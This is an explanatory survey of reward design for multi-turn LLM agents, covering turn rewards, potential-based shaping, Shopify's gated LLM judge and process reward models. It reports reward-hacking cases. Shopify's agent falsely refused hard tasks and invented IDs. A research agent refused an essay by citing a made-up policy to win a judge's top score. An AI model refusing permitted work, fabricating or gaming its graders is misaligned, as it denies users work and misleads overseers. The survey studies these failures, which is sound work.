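On a first reading, seven sensible hand-set reward values lowered the larger model's score by 14 points, and recalibrating them reversed the loss. The problem was not visible in the training score, because both versions of the larger model passed about 56% of their attempts during training.

However, Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. The run with the outcome reward used a rate three times as high. They attribute 25% to the diluted training signal and only 5% to advantages with the wrong sign, the problem that the paper presents as fundamental. This split is an estimate, because they report no run of the larger model that changes only the learning rate.

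Another of their results gives more reason for doubt. They also trained the larger model with ordinary GRPO and an outcome reward, and it scored 54.0%, the same as with the hand-set turn rewards. When all turn rewards are zero, the first term of the MT-GRPO formula disappears, leaving ordinary GRPO. By that formula, this run and the one that scored 68.0% used the same reward and the same advantages. Something else must have caused the 14-point difference between them, which is as large as the difference under investigation.

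Training length is one possible explanation. The successful outcome-only run lasted 60 steps, the ordinary GRPO run 480, and the run with hand-set turn rewards 187. The smaller model's score with an outcome reward declined significantly after step 70, so the 68.0% may be largely due to stopping early.

Chance could also explain these gains. With 200 simulated conversations per model, the margin of error for the difference between two pass rates is roughly nine points. Recalibrated rewards beat the outcome reward by only 1.5 points on the larger model, or three conversations. The smaller model's gain of 2.9 points over no training is also well within the margin. The smaller model's best result appears as 66.7% in one place and 68.0% in another, but the 68.0% run was longer and also included the repaired comparison and a new prompt.

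The 14-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, so the study gives good evidence that a training run with reasonable-looking turn rewards can fail. It gives much weaker evidence that the rewards were the main cause, and hardly any that recalibrated turn rewards are better than none.

### A sales agent with two kinds of goal

The airline agent's turn rewards were meant only to help it reach a correct final database. In sales, the company also cares about the turns themselves, because an agent that repeats itself annoys customers even if it closes the deal. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) describe a sales agent at Meituan, a Chinese platform for deliveries and local services. The researchers trained it on conversations with a simulated customer that they built from records of real sales calls.

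The reward for a whole conversation combines a bonus for a sale, which an LLM judge decides, with a deduction for false promises and forbidden terms. The reward for each turn follows hand-written rules. A reply of about 30 tokens earns close to 1, and shorter or longer replies earn less. A reply that breaks the rules on repetition and scripted language gets −2 instead. However, the formula in the appendix applies this penalty only if a reply is both too repetitive and too close to the standard sales script, so a very repetitive reply in the agent's own words would still earn the length reward. This may be a slip in the formula, but such slips are easy to make and hard to notice.

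If designers simply add the two rewards, the one that varies more dominates. Suppose the advantages for sales typically vary by 5 and those for wording by 0.2. Before using the combined advantage, the training program divides it by its overall standard deviation, which is almost exactly 5. A reply that is better worded than usual by 0.2 then gets an extra 0.04, which has almost no influence. Yang, Jian and colleagues therefore normalise the two advantages separately and add them afterwards:

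$$A_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A_{\text{turn}}-\mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A_{\text{session}}-\mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in the current batch, and both weights $w$ are 1. In the example, the better wording now gets +1 instead of +0.04. A second model learns to predict the two kinds of reward separately, so each advantage has its own baseline.

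The resulting agent made a sale in 24.44% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.88% for GRPO and 22.23% before reinforcement learning. Repetition between turns fell from 15.29% with GRPO to 2.71%. The score for compliance with sales rules rose from 65.40 to 66.72.

It is less clear that separate normalisation caused these gains. When Yang, Jian and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of their system, the agent still made a sale in 24.13% of conversations, so only 0.31 of the 1.56 percentage points gained over GRPO depend on it. Without it, compliance was lower, at 64.09, but the agent repeated itself less, in 1.68% of cases. If the sales reward had been outweighing the rules on wording, removing separate normalisation should have increased repetition.

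In discussing this experiment, the researchers describe the opposite problem, in which steady turn rewards dilute the rarer signal from successful sales. Either problem can occur because each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within a batch, which changes as the agent learns. Normalising each reward separately fixes the balance, but it can also magnify trivial differences. Once nearly all replies are about 30 tokens long, the standard deviation is very small, and dividing by it makes a difference of a few tokens seem important.

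All these figures come from simulated customers. Conversion rates in the simulator had a correlation of 0.97 with real ones across 50 combinations of product and customer type, which suggests that the simulator captures which products are hard to sell. The correlation does not show that a tactic that works on simulated customers also works on real ones, and Yang, Jian and colleagues report no trial of the trained agent with real customers.

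### The case for rewarding only the result

Given these problems, a company might prefer not to use turn rewards. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at Meituan, argue for giving an agent a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. They argue that this leaves the agent free to find its own route through a conversation. It also gives the agent no reward for tool calls that are correctly formatted but useless, and does not discourage trial and error.

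They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the retail and airline tasks of Tau-Bench, the year before Amity's study claimed the first published training results on that benchmark. They first trained each model to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Tau2-Bench's airline tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% before training, 31.1% after imitation and 45.4% after reinforcement learning. On telecom tasks, which were not used in training, imitation lowered its score from 24.8% to 19.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.3%.

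So a simple reward can teach an agent a lot. But Zhao and colleagues did not train the same models with turn rewards, so their results do not show that the simple reward is better.

Designers of an outcome reward also have to decide what counts as success. Tau-Bench normally fails an agent that completes the task but does not give the customer a required piece of information, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent that completes the task therefore gets the same reward whether or not it informs the customer. Arora and colleagues found the same gap at Uber.

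The reward also treats all failures alike. When the agent can't solve a solvable task, it earns 0 whether it transfers the customer to a human or cancels the wrong flight, though an airline would prefer the transfer. Transfers to humans became less frequent during training. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on tools that contribute little, which is probably right for tasks the agent has learned to solve. For tasks it hasn't learned to solve, the reward gives it no reason to ask for help.

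Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a related weakness in single turns. Outcome-only training had mostly taught their model to recover from errors. They compared the model's next actions in the same situations before and after training, using two tasks in which a program can score each step: a programming task with repeated attempts and a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% in the puzzle. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7% of situations.

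An agent needs extra turns to recover from a mistake. When a 4-billion-parameter model had the full ten turns for the programming task, training raised its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts from 48.3% to 59.0%. When it had a quarter of the turns, training lowered that chance from 34.0% to 29.2%. For an airline, the greater concern is that the agent may be unable to undo a mistake, for instance if somebody else has taken the seat it cancelled.

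Accurate turn rewards can help. In the lake puzzle, a program can calculate exactly how good each move is, and a reward based on those values made the agent much better when turns were limited. On a tool-use benchmark, where nobody can calculate such values, methods that tried to assign credit to individual turns did about as well as GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues also found a remedy that keeps the outcome reward, so a company can try it without writing new rewards. They varied the number of turns the agent could use during training, which made early mistakes more harmful. In the programming task, this raised the success rate from 29.2% to 38.1% when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and raised it slightly when the agent had all ten.

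### Changing only the reward

The best way to compare outcome and turn rewards is to keep everything else the same. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) did this in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using a 7-billion-parameter model in TextWorld, a text adventure game with built-in rewards for intermediate steps. They varied how often the agent received a reward and trained it with both PPO, which relies on a critic, and RLOO, which compares attempts with one another, much as GRPO does. The untrained model won 29% of games.

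| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (outcome only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With PPO, only the most frequent rewards improved results, while RLOO did equally well with both levels of turn reward. Each figure comes from 100 games, so gaps of around 12 points could be chance, but the gains from the most frequent rewards are larger than that. These rewards come from the game itself, where the steps that lead to the goal are known exactly. The results therefore show what good turn rewards can do, but Amity's designers had to guess which steps to reward.

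Wang and Ammanabrolu then compared sources of reward on real programming problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model and GRPO. A reward of 1 for passing every test raised the score only from the untrained model's 4% to 4.2%, while a reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. The score reached 7.2% when a specialised 8-billion-parameter model wrote the tests for the reward, and 9.3% when GPT-4.1 wrote them.

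A likely reason for the first result is that most groups of attempts contained only failures, so GRPO had nothing to compare. Partial credit solves this, but the agent still receives it at the end of an attempt. The experiment therefore supports finer outcome rewards but provides little evidence about turn rewards.

The size of the gain also calls for some caution. Wang and Ammanabrolu measure success on these problems by the share of tests passed, which is also what the winning reward was based on, so an agent can score higher without completely fixing more bugs. The evaluation also included only 25 problems.

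In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) use the most detailed hand-set scheme of this kind. They cut longer tasks into single steps with known correct tool calls and gave points for the right tool, the right parameter names and the right values. A formula converts the points into a score from −3 to 3. With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 58.4% on a benchmark of tool calls. But most of that benchmark tests short exchanges, and the trained model scored only 18.1% on the multi-turn tasks.

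The partial credit in this scheme helps an agent that is new to the task learn the format, but it would also reward the airline agent more for a harmful action than for a careful one. Suppose the agent should cancel a particular reservation with a tool whose only parameter is the reservation number. If it cancels the wrong reservation, it still gets the tool and the parameter name right, so it earns two points out of three, which the formula converts to +1. If it makes no call and asks the customer to confirm the number, it gets −3.

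Qian and colleagues also tested an extra reward for longer reasoning, since other researchers had found that longer reasoning often goes with better answers. The reward reached its maximum of 1 at 512 tokens of reasoning. The smallest model did reason for longer, but its score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its accuracy at recognising when none of the available tools was suitable fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. A 3-billion-parameter model lost about four points, and a model from a different family gained one. As with Amity's lookups, the designers had rewarded something that often accompanies good work, but that the agent could produce without doing the work any better.

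### Turn rewards that leave the goal unchanged

There is one family of turn rewards that cannot cause this problem, at least in theory. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best behaviour. Their answer uses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state of the task. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must equal the change in potential:

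$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding a reward of this form does not change which behaviours are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Summing the changes in potential over a whole attempt cancels all but the first and last values. If the potential is 0 whenever an attempt ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every attempt from the same start gets the same total, so the additions cannot make a worse attempt outscore a better one.

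*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. Riding forward now earns 2 points and riding back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point on every loop and scores highest by circling forever. If the bonus comes instead from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, riding back loses an extra 3 points and circling no longer gains points. A 1998 experiment had produced the same circling, with a simulated bicycle riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

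The theorem doesn't cover Amity's first values because the rewards for lookups are never subtracted later. An attempt with ten different lookups gets 3.0 for them and an attempt with two gets 0.6, whereas a potential would add the same total to both. If training added up the rewards, a failed attempt with ten lookups would score higher than a successful one with two lookups and one correct call, which gets 0.6 + 1.0 + 1, or 2.6. The penalty for repeated calls doesn't prevent this, since an agent can search for flights on ten different dates. MT-GRPO compares rewards across attempts before adding them, so Amity's agent didn't train on these exact totals, but the comparison doesn't restore the theorem's guarantee.

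The theorem does not cover the recalibrated values either, because each correct call still adds a permanent 1.0. Nor does it cover Meituan's length reward, which gives up to 1 for every reply and can therefore total more over a longer conversation.

A reward the theorem does not cover can still work well. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler additions to the reward, without the guarantee. Klassen points out that the guarantee extends to near-optimal behaviour. It does not cover how quickly an agent learns, so a badly chosen potential can slow learning even though it leaves the goal unchanged.

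Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the highest future reward the agent can expect from each state. For an airline agent with an outcome reward of 1 or 0, this is its chance of success if it acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the chance starts at 0.5 and a lookup of the fare rules raises it to 0.7, which earns the agent 0.2. If the agent then cancels the wrong reservation and the chance drops to 0.1, that turn earns −0.6. When the attempt ends, the potential returns to 0, which subtracts another 0.1, so the additions total −0.5. In a successful attempt, the correct cancellation might raise the chance from 0.7 to 0.95, which earns 0.25, and the end would then subtract 0.95. The additions again total −0.5, so the successful attempt still scores exactly 1 point more than the failed one.

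These rewards would have solved Amity's problem, because the useful lookup keeps its 0.2 even if the agent later makes a mistake. But no designer can write down the chance of success at every point in every conversation, so designers have to estimate it from data, as methods that learn step scores try to do. Amity's recalibration did part of this by measuring which kinds of action accompany success, but it gave every lookup the same value, whether the agent was reading the fare rules it needed or searching for a flight nobody had asked about.

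## Shopify's store assistant: a language model as the grader

Sidekick is an assistant for merchants who run online shops on Shopify's software. A merchant can ask it for a list of customers in Toronto or for a product description that search engines will pick up. A program can't check all of this work the way it can check an airline agent's final database. Two good descriptions may share almost no words, so comparing the agent's version with a correct one would not work. Shopify therefore made a language model part of the reward.

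### A gate in front of the judge

Shopify described this reward in 2025, in an account of how it trained models for Sidekick's individual skills with GRPO. Programs first check an output's syntax and whether it fits the schema, which defines the fields and values that Shopify's systems accept. An LLM judge then grades whether a valid output does what the merchant asked. Shopify calls this a gated reward and describes it only in words, but its simplest form would be

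$$r(x,y) = v_1(y)\,v_2(y)\,J(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the merchant's request and $y$ is the agent's output. The syntax check $v_1$ and the schema check $v_2$ are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1. Because the reward is the product of these terms, an output that fails either check gets a reward of 0, however high the judge's score. If the reward were their sum, a well-written query that doesn't run could still get part of the reward.

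One of Shopify's examples is a request to "segment customers with status enabled". A segment is a saved group of customers, which the agent defines by writing a filter in Shopify's query language. According to Shopify's help pages, a customer's account status can be declined, disabled, enabled or invited, and "enabled" means the customer has created an account. Three attempts at this request might go as follows.

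| Filter | Syntax | Schema | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `customer_account_status = ENABLED` | 0 (no quotation marks) | – | – | 0 |
| `customer_account_status = 'ACTIVE'` | 1 | 0 (no such status) | – | 0 |
| `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How Shopify made the judge

To build the judge, Shopify sampled real conversations and had at least three product experts label them on several criteria, including safety and whether the agent achieved the merchant's goal. ZenML's *Building and Evaluating Sidekick* (2026), a summary of a talk by Shopify's engineers, reports that five experts labelled about 200 conversations for the first set.

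The engineers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose two experts each call 80 of 100 conversations good. They would agree on 68 of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

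That is the level of agreement Shopify found among its experts. Its first judge had a kappa of only 0.02, and the engineers revised the prompt until the kappa reached 0.61. In the example, a kappa of 0.02 would mean agreeing with an expert on about 69 conversations, and 0.61 on about 88. The first judge would have seemed passable by raw agreement, although it was hardly better than chance.

A judge could score above the experts' 0.69, which Shopify treats as the maximum, though 0.69 is a reasonable practical target. If two experts are each right about 90% of conversations and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82%, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that only matches the experts' agreement with each other may therefore still make as many mistakes as one expert.

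The labels also depend on a clear rubric. In a later account, Shopify advises having two experts independently label 25 random conversations, and rewriting the rubric if their kappa is around 0.2. That sample is large enough to reveal an unusable rubric, but far too small to distinguish a kappa of 0.6 from 0.7.

### New labels for each skill

Every new skill needs its own measure of quality, according to Toloka, a company that labels data for Shopify. A judge that grades customer segments well has no criteria for grading automated workflows or sales reports. Each skill also has its own errors, which often produce no error message. In segmentation, for example, a filter for "last month" may contain fixed dates, so it will be wrong next year. A filter may also leave out half of a compound request.

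Toloka's experts grade conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Shopify's own team reviews a sample of their labels each week. Within a month, this work raised the segmentation judge's average accuracy across classes from 75% to 89% by changing only the prompt. Toloka sells this service, so it benefits from the conclusion that each skill needs it.

Shopify's experience with another skill supports the same conclusion. It trained a model to build workflows, which are automated rules for running a shop, and tested it on 300 handwritten examples. The model did as well as the existing agent on these examples, but when Shopify gave it 1% of real traffic, merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often. The examples had left out common requests, such as editing an existing workflow. The engineers then collected human labels on hundreds of conversations and calibrated a new judge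 for this skill.

### What the agent learned

During GRPO training on some skills, accuracy rose from 79% to 99%, according to ZenML. The engineers found this suspicious and read the outputs themselves. Shopify lists three ways the agent exploited the reward.

The agent had learned to decline difficult tasks and explain why it couldn't help. In one case that ZenML reports, it wrongly replied that it did not support writing text for search engines, and the judge gave the reply a high score. A judge needs information about what the agent can do to recognise such a claim as false. Suppose the agent gets a hard request right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of its refusals. Refusing then earns twice as much reward as trying, on average. On an easy request that the agent gets right 90% of the time, trying still earns a higher reward, so the agent learns to refuse only the hard ones.

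It also invented IDs and used values that do not exist. A schema check can easily catch false values by comparing them with a fixed list, so the checking programs must have had gaps. Invented IDs are harder to catch because a product ID is a long number, and checking its format cannot show whether the shop sells that product.

The third exploit was to use customer tags for almost everything. Tags are labels that merchants make up, such as "VIP" or "wholesale". When asked for customers with status enabled, the agent wrote `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'`. This finds customers the merchant has tagged "enabled", and most shops probably have none.

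The filter passed the syntax check because it is correctly written, and it passed the schema check because it uses the tag field. According to Shopify's *Segment query language reference*, the account status field accepts only values from a fixed list, but the tag field accepts any text, and Shopify does not check whether a tag exists. An agent unsure of the right field can therefore turn nearly any request into a valid tag filter.

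That left only the judge to catch such filters, and ZenML reports that it marked them as correct. This is probably because the filter repeats the merchant's own word and filtering by tag is often right. For a request for VIP customers, it may be the only correct answer. Rejecting the filter here depended on recognizing "enabled" as one of Shopify's account statuses, which the judge's prompt evidently did not make clear enough.

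Suppose the tag filter is a fourth attempt alongside the three in the table. If the judge wrongly accepts it, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and GRPO gives the tag filter and the correct filter the same advantage of +1. With a correct judge, the tag filter would get a reward of 0, and the correct filter would have an advantage of about +1.73, compared with about −0.58 for each of the others. The wrong verdict therefore reinforces the tag filter and weakens the reinforcement of the correct one.

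Running the filter would not show whether it is correct either, because even the correct filter could return an empty segment in some shops. The help pages note that customers can also have the status "disabled" because the shop uses Shopify's newer type of account.

### Repairs and results

Shopify updated both the checking programs and the judges to recognise these exploits. The accuracy of syntax checking rose from about 93% to about 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Correlation is a different measure from kappa, so this does not show that the judges had exceeded the experts' kappa of 0.69.

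Shopify reports that after the repairs, reinforcement learning with a carefully calibrated judge produced whole conversations only as good as those from supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains a model to imitate examples of good work. The company gives no scores for this comparison.

Shopify has since reported better results with an agent that answers merchants' questions by querying their shop data. A group of stronger models critiques failed conversations, and the agent replays them with a hint. Human experts correct those that still fail. A smaller model imitates the repaired conversations, then trains with GRPO, using the judge's scores as the reward. The smaller model now outperforms the frontier model it replaced, and Shopify estimates that it costs about $1 million a year to run instead of $27 million.

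This is a considerable practical success, but Shopify does not report the model's quality after imitation alone, so it is unclear how much GRPO contributed. It is also unclear how far the improvement was measured by the same judge that supplied the reward. Shopify also tests its judges by checking whether they would have picked the winners of past experiments with real users, and by deliberately making the agent worse in one respect to see whether the matching score falls. These tests can expose a poor judge, but they use failures that the engineers thought of, and an agent in training may find others. Toloka still names unnecessary refusals as one of the two main causes of poor quality in segmentation and analytics, although it does not say whether training caused them.

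### A better judge can still be fooled

Shopify's engineers improved the judge each time they found an exploit. It is natural to hope that a good enough judge would eventually leave nothing to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple way to see the difficulty. It writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

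where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or self-praise, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise largely averages out over many attempts. Bias does not, because an agent can earn more every time by producing the feature that the judge favours. A kappa of 0.61 doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise and how much is bias. It also comes from ordinary conversations, in which the agent had not yet learned to exploit the judge.

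In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether better judges prevent the problem. They needed a standard that could grade thousands of answers, so they treated the 0-to-9 scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true objective. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the judges that reasoned first had learned to do so by imitating the large model's reasoning.

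The researchers then used each judge as the reward for training three small language models on general requests, such as writing an essay. Finally, the large model graded the trained agents on 1,000 new requests. The table compares five of the judges. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for numerical scores. A score of 100 would be perfect agreement.

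| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with large model | Agents' final scores from large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the large model | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the large model | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the large model | 89.3 | High |

With judges that did not reason, the agents learned to score well only with the judge that trained them. Most eventually scored close to its maximum of 9, while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed and the one with the lowest succeeded, so choosing a judge by its agreement on existing answers, as Shopify did, would have worked badly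 here.

The agents trained with the two successful judges seemed to have solved the problem, since the large model's scores rose along with the judge's. But when Liu and colleagues read the output of one agent, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it no longer did the tasks. One task was to write 350 words on the habits a person should change to succeed. The agent refused, citing a platform policy. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer was over, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The large model accepted the invented policy and gave the reply a 9. The agent used this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

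The large model already had instructions to give very poor marks to answers designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues added further warnings about this trick, but it still worked, and it also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the agent scored 89.6%, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Another agent, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8%. It inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

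So reasoning made the judges better at predicting the large model's scores, including its mistakes. A likely explanation is that a judge that imitates the large model's reasoning also learns to overlook the same flaws, so the agent could train against the small judge until it found a kind of answer that both wrongly scored highly. The experiment would have looked like a success if nobody had read the answers.

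The study is a limited guide to enterprise agents because its tasks were single requests without tools, its agents were small, and its judges are well behind the best current models. It also had no gate. A program that requires every reply to a segmentation request to contain a valid filter would reject a refusal based on an invented policy. Still, Shopify found a very similar trick in a live product, where the agent also earned a high score by claiming it couldn't help.

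### Finding the loophole before training

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a way to estimate which of a judge's loopholes an agent will find. It multiplies how often the untrained agent produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and calls the product the exposure. Suppose Sidekick's model wrongly uses a tag filter in 5% of attempts and the judge accepts 90% of those, while it invents an ID in 10% of attempts and the judge accepts 20%. The exposures are 4.5% and 2%, so the tag filter loophole is more urgent to fix even though invented IDs are more common.

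Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven judges. The bad answers included a lone opening bracket and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

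This can make a more accurate judge worse as a reward. One judge was 97.9% accurate and a related one 93.3%, but the more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, agents exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

None of the exploitation occurred on easy problems. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, so training reinforces a trick most strongly on problems where legitimate attempts fail. This fits Shopify's observation that the agent declined difficult tasks, and it suggests that designers should check a judge most carefully on requests the agent usually gets wrong.

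The method's practical weakness is that a company can measure exposure only for tricks it has already thought of. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns, which they had to add to the agent's earlier training because the model hardly ever produced them by itself. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a different one later took over.

Wahi (2026) ran systems that automatically improve prompts for contract review and similar work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, he concludes more generally that a judge's verdict should only be advisory, and that a program's rejection should always override the judge's approval. Shopify's gate follows the same rule. But the programs need testing too. In one of Wahi's early systems, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped giving scores, and the program that read its output filled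 in a 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the useless prompt.

A stronger program check for the "status enabled" request could run the agent's filter and a correct one on the same test shop and compare the two lists of customers. If the shop contained both customers with accounts and customers tagged "enabled", the tag filter would fail whatever the judge thought of it. But an expert would have to write the correct filter for each training request, which is much of the work that a judge is meant to save. A product description has no correct answer to compare with, so the judge's opinion would still decide the reward.

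## Step rewards without step-by-step human labels

An ideal turn reward would measure how much each turn changes the agent's chance of success, but nobody can calculate that for a real company task. A process reward model learns to estimate this from many steps that have already been scored. The obvious way to get those scores is to ask people. In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. A model trained on such feedback solved 78% of a representative set of problems from the MATH benchmark and clearly beat one trained only on final answers.

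*MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical problems with images, describes human step labels as high-quality but slow, costly and hard to collect in large numbers, especially in fields that need experts. Company work also needs experts. IBM's 819 recorded diagnoses contain 12,079 turns. If an engineer needs five minutes to judge each turn, labeling them all would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly $120,000 at $120 an hour, the top rate recruiters advertise for software engineers. The labels would also cover only the mistakes of the agents IBM recorded, and a newer agent will make different ones.

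### Why a turn is harder to judge than a line of algebra

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that an agent's actions lack the clear-cut correctness of a line of algebra, which a mathematician can usually check against the lines above it without reading the rest of the solution. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press the back button and lose almost nothing. An agent that has to post a comment may first need to leave the page and log in, which looks like a step away from the goal.

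The effect of a turn also depends on systems outside the agent. In mathematics, the next state is the old text plus a new line, but Choudhury (2025) points out in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* that an agent's actions have uncertain effects. In the checkout incident, an engineer might see that the agent sensibly searched the payment service's logs and found nothing. Whether that search was useful depends on what the agent concluded from the empty result several turns later.

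A language model can label steps more cheaply, but it has the same difficulty. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains an agent that answers questions by searching documents, using step labels from an open model, QwQ-32B. The researchers audited 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with 84% of the labels. Cohen's kappa between QwQ-32B's labels and a frontier model's was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller has to decide whether a thought adds useful information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, so the 84% agreement is weak evidence of how accurate those labels are.

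### Running the agent on from each turn

Researchers in mathematics found a way to replace the labellers with computing time. As *MM-PRM* explains, a method called Math-Shepherd stops a solution after a certain step, lets the model finish it many times, and scores the step by the share of correct results. For an agent, this estimate is

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Here $s_t$ is everything that has happened before turn $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action in that turn, and $r_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails.

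Suppose the outage agent has traced the checkout errors to the payment service. From that point, it finds the cause in 6 of 8 continuations. In its next turn, it restarts the service, which wipes the list of open connections, and only 2 of 8 continuations from there succeed. The estimated chance of success has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, so the restart scores −0.5.

With eight runs, the margin of error for this difference is about 0.42, so the true effect could be anywhere between −0.1 and −0.9. Most turns have a much smaller effect than this restart. To measure a change of 0.05 with a margin of error of the same size, the program would need nearly 800 runs before the turn and another 800 after it.

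Even eight runs from each point require a lot of computation in long tasks. A task with 20 turns has 20 points from which to continue, one at the start of each turn, so a single recorded attempt needs 160 extra runs. If each run ends at turn 20, they contain 1,680 turns in total, 84 times as many as the original attempt. Each run also has to start from the right state. In mathematics, copying the text so far is enough, but the outage agent needs its test system restored exactly as it was, including the logs and any settings the agent has changed. A conversation with a real customer cannot be restarted.

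Some versions simplify the score and lose much of this information. Xi and colleagues describe earlier work that gives an action a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the situations before and after the restart both get a 1, so the score doesn't reflect the damage. An action that leaves the agent with a 20% chance of success would get a 1 about 83% of the time with eight continuations, and more often with more.

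*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) gives an idea of how often such labels are wrong. It uses continuations to label the steps a model takes to write a software test that exposes a bug. The researchers inspected 450 labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They may have been more inclined to agree with the labels because they were reviewing them rather than writing their own. At that error rate, a 20-turn trajectory would contain about two wrong labels on average.

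Running more continuations doesn't remove two other errors. First, continuations measure the current agent's chance of success, so a step that uncovers something useful will score badly if the agent doesn't yet know how to use it. Second, the method needs a trusted check of the final result, and any flaw in that check affects the step scores. If the outage agent's judge accepted unnecessary refusals, as Shopify's did, turns that led to those refusals would score well.

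### Cheaper scores for agents

Choudhury's method for agents has the agent attempt each task several times from the beginning, rather than restarting it in the middle. A program stores every turn with the attempts that contain it. A turn's score is the average result of all attempts that took the same action in the same situation. A process reward model learns to predict these scores. The agent then trains to raise the predicted score without drifting far from its previous version, and the cycle repeats with the improved agent.

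Choudhury tested this in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A model with 3 billion parameters, already trained to imitate examples, succeeded in 64.9% of unseen games, and in 88.1% after three rounds of further training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, succeeded in 76.1% without training on the game. This is good evidence that the method can train a tool-using agent in a simple world. It doesn't show how much the step scores contributed, because Choudhury reports no agent trained directly on the outcome reward.

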